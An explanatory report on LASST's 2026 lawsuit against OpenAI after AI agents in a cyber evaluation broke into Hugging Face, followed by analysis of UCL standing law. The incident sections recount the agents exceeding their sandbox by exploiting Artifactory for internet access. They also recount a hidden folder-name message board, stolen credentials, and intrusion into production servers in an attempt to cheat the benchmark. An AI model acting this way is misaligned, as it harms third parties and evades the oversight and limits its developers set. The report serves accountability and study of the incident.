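# The LASST lawsuit against OpenAI over its AI agents' breach of Hugging Face

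## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

On 29 September 2026 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), with the law firm Gerstein Harrow, sued OpenAI because its AI agents had broken into the systems of another technology company, Hugging Face, that July. The suit, filed in San Francisco Superior Court, uses California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices, to enforce the state's anti-hacking law (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). LASST wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from entering other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. It is also seeking attorneys' fees, but not damages.

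The public record of the July breach comes mostly from the two companies involved. Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July and a detailed timeline on 27 July. OpenAI published a first statement on 21 July and a long technical report on 26 August. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent study of the agents' behavior the same day as OpenAI's report. LASST took much of its account from OpenAI's report and METR's, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Because a good part of the allegations comes from OpenAI itself, there is less room than usual to dispute what happened. Outsiders still depend on logs that OpenAI holds for events inside its network. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings.

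### What OpenAI was testing

Hugging Face runs a platform where companies and researchers publish AI models and datasets. Much of it is open to anyone, but users also keep private datasets there. Hugging Face's servers automatically read and process uploaded datasets, and this processing was the entry point for the breach.

An AI agent is an AI model set up to carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, without a person directing each step. An OpenAI guide describes agents as able to "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", a phrase quoted in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a separate suit against OpenAI and four other AI companies. One model can power hundreds of agents at once, each with its own task. OpenAI tests agents in a sandbox, a closed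 computing environment meant to keep them away from the internet and other systems.

The tests in this case were cyber-capability evaluations, which score how well a model can find weaknesses in software and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it runs them before releasing a model, to learn what the model can do and what safeguards the public version will need. It ran these tests without its production classifiers, the filters on its public models that detect and block high-risk cyber activity, because a low score with the filters on might reflect the filters rather than the model's ability.

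The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made by researchers at UC Berkeley, the Max Planck Institute, UC Santa Barbara and Arizona State University, as the software developer Willison (2026) notes on his blog. *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduced it, describes 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the browser engine V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). In each task, the agent has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, the "flag".

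Some of these tasks may have no solution. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, about 22 per cent. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The trouble came overwhelmingly from agents that were stuck on these tasks, were allowed a very large amount of computation, and whose training had made them tend not to give up.

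### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet, but it was connected to Artifactory, a third-party program that OpenAI hosted on its own network so that agents could install software packages without connecting to the internet themselves. Agents had already misused Artifactory in May and June, and in early July they overloaded it so badly that it went down. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

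Within a day, on 8 July, agents regained internet access by exploiting a flaw in the rebuilt Artifactory server to make it fetch web pages for them. The first page they reached was a public bug tracker. The same day, an agent began leaving notes in folder names on the server, where other agents could read them. OpenAI calls this a message board. It let agents that should have been working in isolation on separate tasks share passwords, tools and discoveries.

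Agents then searched for ExploitGym answers. On 9 July one of them took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running for a related benchmark called CyberGym. It found no useful answers there, but agents used the application as a base for what followed. Modal has confirmed that its own platform and isolation were not breached. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials already exposed in a public dataset, checked that they worked, and posted them to the message board.

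Agents entered Hugging Face's internal systems on 11 July. One agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers return confidential information when they processed it. This information included credentials for the company's production environment, the live systems that run its service. Later that day, agents used a second weakness to run their own commands on one of those servers. From there they collected more credentials and moved into other systems. By early on 12 July, they had administrator-level access or control of the underlying machines in several clusters, or groups of linked servers.

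According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private benchmark files, including a 731-megabyte CyberGym file. On 13 July they altered one private code repository and proposed the change for adoption, but it was never released.

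The breach affected Hugging Face's customers much less than the company itself. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from the summary of the company's timeline. According to the timeline, the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets that appeared to be linked to ExploitGym or CyberGym, and the only customer records it read were technical data about search queries. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets.

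Two OpenAI models powered the agents. An experimental model that OpenAI used only for internal research caused most of the damage. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to the public, but it ran here without classifiers and with reduced safeguards. GPT-5.6 agents reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data into a public dataset.

### An attempt to cheat

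Hugging Face's investigators concluded that the whole intrusion was "an attempt to cheat the evaluation" by an agent that inferred the platform might hold the benchmark's solutions and went to get them. OpenAI reached the same conclusion. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend. The problem is old and common, but it usually involves something like looking up an answer on a public website.

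The agents cheated by breaking into Hugging Face, but this could not have raised their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the agents already had the correct flag, because anyone who reads ExploitGym's public code can work it out. But some agents had read the benchmark's paper, which describes a second check on whether the solver used the intended weakness, and they told the others through the message board. So the agents kept looking for genuine solutions, although OpenAI's version of the test did not include the second check.

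It is harder to settle how far the agents' reasoning registered that this was hacking, a question that will matter to the legal argument about knowledge. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told readers that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and Fortune (2026) went further in late July, reporting that the AI did not know it was hacking. The excerpts OpenAI released a month later do not fit that report well. One agent's written reasoning described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" before returning to the goal of finding a solution. Another stopped short of running code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others read the message board, described the activity as unethical, and declined to join in. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives its behaviour,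 but these passages at least show that the question of permission came up in the agents' reasoning before and during the intrusion.

### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring system, which uses language models to separate worrying signals from routine noise. Several worrying signals together revealed the intrusion. The last recorded action came on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

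Three days later, Hugging Face disclosed the breach in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It said that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack "end to end" and that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company said it had reported the breach to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

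OpenAI did not know either when it wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. (OpenAI gives this date; *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts the contact on 16 July.) On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about odd activity around Artifactory, and the next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. The two companies had been investigating the same incident, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its clean-up and come across OpenAI's Artifactory server in its investigation.

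OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, calling the incident "unprecedented". It identified the models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed "pre-release model", and acknowledged that the tests had run without production classifiers. A week later it clarified that the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in the same statement. Hugging Face is not a party to LASST's suit.

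Accounts differ on whether OpenAI discovered the agents' activity itself. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had found the activity internally. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November in a separate case, the state alleges that OpenAI, by its own account, learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's technical report supports a version between these two. The 19 July alert was OpenAI's own, but it came almost six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. The agents' activity against OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert, and the company describes that activity as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. The report does not describe OpenAI's monitoring detecting the break-in at Hugging Face while it was under way.

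### How long it lasted and how many agents took part

The published figures for the breach vary a good deal, mostly because they measure different things.

Hugging Face's timeline runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, about four and a half days, including the agents' preparations on other companies' systems. Hugging Face puts the time inside its own infrastructure at "roughly two and a half days", a figure that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* and that California's complaint also uses. This is consistent with OpenAI's log, in which the first Hugging Face secrets leaked at 04:38 UTC on 11 July.

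LASST quotes OpenAI's technical report as saying that the agents went from running code on a single server to administrator-level and host-level access across several clusters in "under 13 hours". That period starts with the first code the agents ran, which OpenAI's log puts at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. Counted from the first leaked secrets, gaining that access took up to a full day.

Hugging Face first reported more than 17,000 recorded events and later about 17,600 actions. Its July notice also contains the looser phrase "tens of thousands", which some press coverage repeated. The 17,600 figure covers only the actions investigators could recover, so the true total may well be higher.

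The number of agents is the least settled figure. LASST alleges that about 1,200 agents used the hidden channel and about 700 of them took part in the attack, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). California alleges "hundreds". Hugging Face wrote of "the agent" in the singular. Its investigators were working from their own platform's logs and what they could retrieve from the launchpad at Modal. Hundreds of agents sharing the same tools and stolen credentials probably looked much like one attacker in that evidence. Some agents refused to take part in the attack, but others among the roughly 500 that LASST doesn't count as participants may simply have read the board and carried on with their own tasks.

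## The parties, the filing and the state of the case

The plaintiff is LASST, a legal advocacy group that had campaigned over OpenAI's governance for more than a year before it sued. LASST's own systems were not hacked, and Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI.

### LASST and its lawyers

Tyler Whitmer founded LASST in 2024, after many years as a commercial litigator and then a partner at a major trial firm, according to *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025), an episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. LASST is a 501(c)(3) organisation, the American tax category for charities. Press reports and its fundraising page place it in New York, though a court filing from November gives a Washington address. On the fundraising page, LASST says its main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI and biotechnology. It files amicus briefs (arguments submitted to a court by someone outside the case),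 requests public records, and follows rulings on who is responsible for what AI agents do. Its senior counsel, Ben Rashkovich, used to work in the technology enforcement division of the Federal Trade Commission, as Tech Policy Press' *Ben Rashkovich* notes. That agency enforces the federal ban on unfair business practices.

Little is public about who funds LASST. Its fundraising page lists a few individual donors and no institutions, and a joint appeal there with another watchdog group had raised $490. American charities must make their annual tax returns public but can withhold donors' names, so LASST's returns would show the size of its budget but might not show who is paying for this case.

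LASST's work on OpenAI began with the company's plan to restructure. OpenAI started as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and the nonprofit controlled its business. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control and leave the nonprofit as a minority shareholder. The advocacy group Encode filed a brief against the plan in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and LASST helped write it. LASST also helped organise Not For Private Gain, a coalition whose open letter of April 2025 asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. Fortune reported at the time that more than 30 experts had signed the letter, including nine former OpenAI employees and Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face.

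The attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring in October 2025 after obtaining 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal. LASST claims some of the credit on its fundraising page. Whitmer was more cautious on the podcast, where he said he thought outside pressure had made a difference but doubted that anyone would ever know how much. He cited as one small sign of its influence an agreement's use of the word "primacy", which is not a standard legal term but had appeared in the coalition's advocacy.

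In September 2026, the same month as the lawsuit, Whitmer and two LASST colleagues joined two Encode staff in a further update. Not For Private Gain (2026) argued that OpenAI's own disclosures strongly suggested the July breach was "foreseeable and avoidable", and urged the attorneys general to watch whether OpenAI keeps its commitments. The lawsuit lets LASST act without waiting for the attorneys general. But LASST's long record on OpenAI could become a problem, because its right to sue depends on showing that the hours its staff spent on the breach came at a cost. OpenAI could argue, though it has not publicly done so, that those hours cost LASST nothing because watching OpenAI is what it does anyway.

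LASST is representing itself alongside Gerstein Harrow, the firm of Charlie Gerstein and Jason Harrow. In 2020, Harrow argued before the US Supreme Court for Colorado presidential electors who claimed a right to vote against their state's winner, and lost. The firm is probably best known for suing crypto ventures that run largely on automated code and claim to have no owners. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), brought after thieves stole funds from one such venture, a federal judge in San Diego let a negligence claim proceed against people who held its voting tokens. The facts are very different from those of the July breach, but the firm has experience asking courts to hold people responsible for a system that supposedly runs itself.

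### The two defendants

The complaint names OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI Group PBC is the business, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter), and the Foundation is the nonprofit. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from an individual's product-liability suit in the same court, gives their former names as OpenAI OpCo, LLC and OpenAI, Inc. Unlike LASST, Lines also sued a holding company and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

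News coverage does not give LASST's reason for suing the Foundation as well as the company, but OpenAI's structure suggests one. The Foundation holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models and can order it to reduce risks, even by halting a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's case that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Since the decisions that led to the breach were about safety and security, Not For Private Gain concluded that the nonprofit "ultimately must answer" for how it handled the incident. Suing both would also let the court direct an injunction at both the company, which runs the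 tests, and the Foundation, whose committee can stop releases.

The claim against the Foundation nevertheless looks harder to prove. California courts have held, notably in *Emery v. Visa* (2002), that a defendant is liable under the UCL for practices it took part in and controlled, and not merely because of its relationship to whoever carried them out. The power to appoint directors would probably not be enough to make the Foundation liable. LASST would need evidence that the Foundation, most likely through its committee, took part in the testing decisions. LASST's own staff wrote in September that they did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier sandbox failures. The Foundation could also point to testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". However,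 almost every director sits on both boards, so most of the Foundation's directors knew what the company's board knew.

### Why Hugging Face is not the plaintiff

Hugging Face could have brought a simpler case. California's anti-hacking law lets the owner of a computer system sue for compensation and an injunction if a violation caused the owner damage or loss, and Hugging Face had to rebuild systems and replace credentials.

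When OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. About a week later, he publicly asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces, the step-by-step record of what they did, so that researchers could study them. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build cyber defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither request. OpenAI published excerpts of the agents' reasoning in August.

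In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), from an interview on 2 August, Delangue said that cyberattacks "need to stay illegal" and worried about a world in which companies were not accountable for the agents they create. He also attributed this breach to engineers' mistakes. He compared it to people letting a dishwasher run without checking each step, which causes trouble if they put the wrong product in it. He wanted the traces partly to establish whether the error lay with a person, the system or the AI. His emphasis on mistakes may help OpenAI answer LASST's claim that it acted knowingly. But it doesn't settle the point, because someone can knowingly enter a computer without permission and mean no harm.

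Whitmer told WIRED that LASST went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was doing nothing, and that there were "structural reasons" for this. The published quotation does not include those reasons, but several are possible. OpenAI releases open models through Hugging Face's platform and is one of its customers. A lawsuit would have put at risk the computing power Delangue was asking for and let OpenAI's lawyers demand documents about Hugging Face's own security, including the weaknesses that the agents exploited. None of this is evidence of what Hugging Face considered.

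Hugging Face could still bring a claim until July 2029, because the anti-hacking law gives a victim three years to sue.

### The filing and OpenAI's reply

Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarizes the complaint as accusing OpenAI of having "straightforwardly violated California law" by failing to rein in agents that it knew were out of control. According to Constantin, CNBC reported that the suit appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its own rogue systems.

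Whitmer told Lotz that LASST wants to stop development practices that let agents harm outsiders, and to make sure the law has "mechanisms that tie these harms back to a responsible human" or company. He hopes an injunction would push the rest of the industry to change how it develops models too.

OpenAI first responded through the press. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told WIRED that the company took the breach seriously and had since acted on it, but called the suit "completely without merit", as Bot Mutiny reported. OpenAI gave CNBC almost the same statement. OpenAI did not dispute the breach or make a legal argument in either statement, so the statements don't show whether it will challenge LASST's right to sue, the hacking claim, or both.

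### How the case will proceed

Press reports from the days after the filing, up to 3 October 2026, give no case number, judge or hearing date, and mention no response from OpenAI in court. A plaintiff in California normally has 60 days after filing a complaint to serve it (formally deliver it to the defendants), and the defendants then have 30 days to respond. Depending on when LASST served its papers, OpenAI's deadline fell between late October and late December 2026, before any extension.

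OpenAI can respond with an answer, which admits or denies the allegations and lists its defences, or with a demurrer, which asks the judge to dismiss a claim because the law gives no remedy even if the alleged facts are true. A demurrer seems more likely to come first, because LASST took much of its factual account from OpenAI's own report and several of its legal theories are new. Before OpenAI files a demurrer, its lawyers must discuss the objections with LASST's lawyers. If the judge accepts the demurrer, LASST will probably get a chance to rewrite the complaint. If no rewrite could save it, the judge will dismiss the case and LASST can appeal. If the judge rejects the demurrer, OpenAI has to answer. It could ask a higher court to review that ruling early, but those courts seldom agree.

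OpenAI might also try to move the case to federal court. Federal courts can hear a dispute under state law when the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. LASST is from outside California, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. But federal law bars a defendant sued in its home state from moving a case on this basis once the plaintiff has properly served it. Some federal judges have accepted cases that defendants moved before being served. Even then, OpenAI might gain little, because federal courts apply their own test of whether a plaintiff has suffered an injury, and a judge who thought LASST failed it would have to send the case back to San Francisco instead of dismissing it.

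The next stage is discovery, in which each side can demand documents, send the other written questions and question witnesses under oath. In California it can begin within weeks of service, and a demurrer does not automatically pause it. This may be the most valuable part of the case for LASST, which could ask for internal messages about the decision to resume testing on 7 July and for the full traces that Delangue requested. OpenAI would very likely ask the judge to keep such material confidential. The Next Web noted in July that full traces would show competitors in detail how OpenAI's models behave with their guardrails lowered. If the judge agreed, LASST's lawyers might see the traces, but researchers and the public still could not.

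Either side can then ask for judgment without a trial if the evidence leaves no important fact in dispute. Otherwise the case goes to trial, where a judge without a jury will decide both what OpenAI knew about its agents and whether its testing was unfair. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), county prosecutors had sued a company that sold mortgage-payment plans, and the company wanted a jury. The California Supreme Court refused, holding that the UCL sets broad standards of fairness for judges to apply and that the state constitution gives no right to a jury in such cases, even when the government seeks financial penalties. LASST is asking for an injunction, not penalties or damages, so the argument for a jury would be even weaker in its case. Lines has demanded a jury because his complaint combines a UCL claim with claims for negligence and defective products,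 which juries traditionally decide.

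## How a group that was not hacked can sue

California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA, Penal Code section 502), does not give LASST a claim. Subdivision (e) lets only the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data sue. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1812. Comprehensive Computer Data and Access Fraud Act* (2025), the standard jury instruction for these claims, lists ownership as the first thing a plaintiff must prove. LASST owned none of the servers or files that OpenAI's agents reached.

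To get around this, LASST is suing under the UCL, which lets a plaintiff sue over violations of other laws. But private plaintiffs can use the UCL only if they have lost money or property, so LASST also says that it lost staff time because of the breach. Courts settled long ago that a UCL case can be based on violations of another law, but the claim of lost staff time is much easier to challenge. If that claim failed, the case would end before any judge decided whether the July breach was illegal.

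### Borrowing another law

The UCL bans "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and lawyers call each of these three categories a "prong". Under the unlawful prong, a business violates the UCL by violating another statute. LASST bases its claim under this prong on the CDAFA. It also has a claim under the unfair prong, which doesn't require a violation of another statute. LASST has to show a loss for either claim.

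The California Supreme Court confirmed in 1998 that a UCL plaintiff can borrow a statute that gives it no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores*, a company sued a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to children. The Penal Code bans such sales but leaves enforcement to prosecutors, and Lucky argued that a private company couldn't use the UCL to enforce the ban. The court let the case proceed. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), customers accused the bank of violating a federal law on disclosing account fees. Congress had repealed customers' right to sue under that law, but the court allowed the UCL claim because the customers were enforcing the UCL, not the federal law.

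OpenAI could try to use an exception described in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), under which a UCL claim fails if another law actually bars the suit or clearly permits the conduct. The usual example is insurance. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that private parties cannot sue insurers under the Insurance Code's list of unfair practices, and a plaintiff can't avoid that bar by relabelling the claim as a UCL case. OpenAI could argue that the legislature likewise meant section 502(e) to bar suits by anyone except owners and lessees.

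The statute's wording makes that argument difficult. *CA Penal Code § 502* (California Legislature, 2024) gives the owner a right to sue "in addition to any other civil remedy available", which suggests the legislature did not intend that right to be exclusive. Lucky Stores also lost even though the tobacco law gave private plaintiffs no claim at all.

A private plaintiff suing under the UCL can win an injunction or restitution (the return of money), but not damages. Justice Evans explained this in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (2023), the ruling on which LASST's right to sue mostly depends. The UCL does not provide for attorneys' fees either, so LASST needs another legal basis for the fees it wants.

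### The loss requirement

Until 2004, anyone could bring a UCL case for the public's benefit, even if they had not been harmed. Some lawyers abused this. The best-known were the Trevor Law Group, a Beverly Hills firm that sued large numbers of auto repair shops and restaurants over minor violations and pressed them to settle. In November 2004, voters passed Proposition 64, a ballot measure that restricted who could sue.

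Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 17204*, public prosecutors can still sue without showing any loss, so the California Attorney General did not have to show one in the state's suit over the breach. Anyone else must have suffered an actual injury and "lost money or property" because of the practice they are suing over. This is the UCL's test for standing, the right to bring a claim.

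The California Supreme Court read the test generously in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011). Shoppers had bought locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that allegedly contained foreign parts. Kwikset argued that the shoppers had lost nothing because they had received working locks for their money. The court held that they had lost money because they said they would not have bought the locks if the labels had been accurate. It added that the loss can be as small as an "identifiable trifle" and that there is no complete list of the forms a loss can take. One form it mentioned was having to pay for something that would otherwise have been unnecessary.

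*Kwikset* was about customers, so it didn't settle whether an advocacy group loses money when its salaried staff, whom it would have paid anyway, spend their time dealing with a company's misconduct.

### The doctors' association and Aetna

The California Medical Association brought that question to the court. In 2009 the insurer Aetna adopted a policy to discourage doctors in its network from referring patients to providers outside it. Aetna warned some doctors that it might drop them from the network, and dropped others. It said the policy did not interfere with medical judgment and was partly a response to doctors referring patients to facilities in which they had a financial interest. The association thought the policy interfered with decisions that belonged to doctors.

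The association learned of the policy in 2010. Its staff investigated, wrote a three-page guide for doctors who faced termination, dealt with Aetna on their behalf, and asked two state regulators to act. Its general counsel said this took 200 to 250 hours, at least some of which staff would otherwise have spent on other work for members. In July 2012 the association sued under the UCL for an injunction.

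The association had more than 37,000 members, but it couldn't rely on their losses, because under Proposition 64 an organisation must have suffered its own loss. The trial court ruled for Aetna without a trial. The Court of Appeal agreed, reasoning that helping doctors in disputes like this one was part of the association's usual work. If such work counted as a loss, the court said, any group that pursued its mission through advocacy could sue.

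The California Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in July 2023. Evans wrote that staff time is limited, so hours spent on one project must come from another unless the organisation hires more people. Salaried hours therefore have economic value, which an organisation loses when it diverts them to counter an unfair practice. Lawyers call this a diversion of resources. The court also rejected Aetna's argument that only someone who had done business with the defendant could sue. The text of Proposition 64 that voters enacted doesn't require such dealings, although its official explanation included a complaint about plaintiffs who had none. This matters for LASST because its claim does not depend on having bought anything from OpenAI.

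Aetna's other main argument was that it had not caused the association's costs, because the association had chosen to respond. The court doubted that the UCL requires as close a causal link as negligence law does, but it found that the association would meet even that stricter test. It reasoned that doctors under threat were very likely to call the state's leading medical association, which was very likely to help them.

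The court set two limits. An organisation cannot count the cost of preparing or pursuing the UCL lawsuit. The spending must also further a genuine mission that existed before the dispute and respond to a threat to that mission. Aetna had warned that a group with a name like "Californians for Fair Competition" could qualify to sue almost anyone after "a brief stint of advocacy". Evans replied that such a group would struggle to show that it had a mission apart from suing or had taken its staff away from other work.

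Even so, the ruling made UCL cases much easier for advocacy groups to bring. Latham & Watkins, a large corporate law firm, wrote in *California Supreme Court Rules on Unfair Competition Law* that such groups had previously struggled to establish standing and that many new suits might follow.

### What LASST says it lost

LASST alleges in its complaint that it lost "dozens of hours of work", according to Bot Mutiny. LASST says its staff set other projects aside and spent this time explaining the July breach to regulators, civil society groups and the public, in three briefings so far. Constantin adds that LASST also claims to have diverted money. The reported allegations do not include a dollar figure, and the law doesn't require one.

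Suppose a LASST lawyer earns $120,000 a year and costs another $30,000 in benefits and payroll taxes. Over 1,875 working hours, that is $80 an hour. "Dozens" of hours means at least 24, which would be worth $1,920, and 60 hours would be worth $4,800. At the same rate, the medical association's time would have been worth $16,000 to $20,000. These pay figures are invented, but LASST's loss is well above a trifle on any realistic assumption, so its size is unlikely to be the problem.

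The ruling covers work by paid staff but leaves open whether individuals can count their own unpaid time, so LASST is safer relying on employees' hours than on volunteers' hours.

LASST's allegation closely follows the medical association's case. Both groups worked to inform people about a company's conduct, both approached regulators, and both say that their other projects suffered. An earlier case, *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. LT Napa Partners* (2015), is in some ways an even better match. An animal welfare group discovered that a Napa restaurant was still serving foie gras after California had banned its sale. The group investigated and spent months trying to persuade local authorities to enforce the ban. The Court of Appeal held that this effort was a loss under the UCL. Evans relied on that decision, which did not depend on the group having members to protect.

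An allegation that paid staff left other projects to deal with the breach will probably be enough to survive a demurrer, though the judge could ask for more detail. LASST would face a harder test later, when it has to produce evidence. The medical association relied on an estimate from its general counsel, although one of its employees had testified that he knew of no database tracking what it spent on members' questions. The Supreme Court found the association's evidence good enough for a trial but did not decide that it had proved its loss.

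### How OpenAI could attack the loss

OpenAI has not said publicly whether it will dispute LASST's standing. It could do so on four main grounds, some much stronger than others.

#### Briefing people about AI is LASST's ordinary work

LASST exists to respond to events like this one. On its fundraising page in April 2026, the group said it worked "through US courts and public advocacy" to make new technology safer. OpenAI could argue that LASST's staff spent those hours doing their paid jobs.

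The Court of Appeal accepted much the same argument in the Aetna case, and the Supreme Court reversed the decision. The page helps LASST in one respect, because it shows that the mission existed three months before the breach. The spending has to serve the group's mission, so the fact that it did can't by itself count against LASST. LASST needs to show that other work went undone, and it has plenty to point to. For example, a LASST press release describes a brief it filed with a coalition in a federal appeals court, defending laws that make AI companies disclose what is in their training data. If work like that was delayed because of the briefings, LASST should be able to say which project was affected, for how long, and who was working on it.

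In *Friends of the Earth v. Sanderson Farms* (2021), two advocacy groups sued a poultry company under California law over advertisements that called its chicken natural. They had been campaigning against antibiotics in farming for years and had criticised Sanderson as part of that work. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of their case because the advertisements had not made them do anything they weren't already doing. LASST has been watching OpenAI since at least 2025, so OpenAI would probably describe the briefings as a continuation of that work. LASST's best answer is that it had no plans before July to give briefings on an intrusion into Hugging Face.

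#### The breach did not threaten LASST's mission

Under the Aetna ruling, the company's conduct has to threaten what the organisation is trying to do. OpenAI's best argument may be that the July breach posed no such threat to LASST. Evans quoted a federal decision warning that a group can't create an injury by paying to fix a problem "that otherwise would not affect the organization at all". Aetna's policy put the association's own members at risk of losing patients and income, and the breach did nothing comparable to LASST. It might even make LASST's work easier, since regulators become more willing to listen after a dramatic AI accident.

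LASST can reply that its mission is to make technology safer and that agents breaking into other companies' systems make it less safe. The foie gras case supports this argument, because the restaurant's menu threatened the animal welfare group only by frustrating its aims. But the Supreme Court noted that one federal appeals court had refused standing to a group when a law affected only its "pure issue-advocacy", and that the same court had later said the question was still open. Evans did not decide the question, because the medical association also provided services to its members. If the judge sees LASST's briefings as pure advocacy, the Aetna ruling does not clearly cover them.

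#### The breach did not cause the cost

Aetna's argument that the association had simply chosen to respond failed, and OpenAI would struggle to revive it, because an AI safety group could be expected to brief regulators after one of the first known cyberattacks by AI agents. OpenAI could argue more narrowly that the briefings could not counteract an intrusion that was already over. The Supreme Court asked whether an organisation had spent its resources "in response to, and to counteract, the effects" of the misconduct. Aetna was still enforcing its policy when the association went to regulators, and the restaurant was still serving foie gras. The agents' access to Hugging Face ended on 13 July, before the public knew about the breach.

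The answer depends on how LASST describes the practice. If the violation was four days of hacking, OpenAI has a point. But LASST can argue that the practice is broader, and that OpenAI tests dangerous models without adequate safeguards and will continue to do so unless a court stops it. According to Lotz's summary of the complaint, OpenAI's "unlawful and unfair business practices", and not just the hack, diverted LASST's resources. Under that description, briefing regulators was an attempt to prevent the next breach. The broader description fits the unfair prong well, but it fits the unlawful prong less well because LASST has to identify particular acts that violated the CDAFA.

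Courts do require plaintiffs to show that the violation caused their loss. The Lagrisolas, borrowers who sued a mortgage lender under the UCL because it had no California licence, claimed the interest they had paid as their loss. The California courts rejected the claim on appeal later in 2023, because the Lagrisolas had agreed to the loan, paid the interest it called for, and not shown that the missing licence cost them anything. LASST's causal link is stronger, because without the breach it would have had no reason to brief anyone.

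#### LASST was preparing to sue

*Two Jinn v. Government Payment Service* (2015) shows how this kind of claim can fail. A bail agency investigated an unlicensed rival, sued it under the UCL, and claimed the cost of the investigation as its loss. The Court of Appeal did not count that cost as a loss because the agency had paid for the investigation to gather evidence.

LASST is exposed to this argument in a way the medical association was not. The association spent about two years dealing with Aetna's policy before it sued. LASST filed its complaint ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, and less than five weeks after OpenAI published the technical report on which much of the complaint relies. LASST is also a small group of lawyers whose regular work is litigation, and it is representing itself. The people who prepared the briefings may well have drafted the complaint, using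 the same documents. OpenAI could also point to a November suit against five AI companies, in which LASST and Gerstein Harrow represent the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits, as a sign that UCL litigation is becoming LASST's main business.

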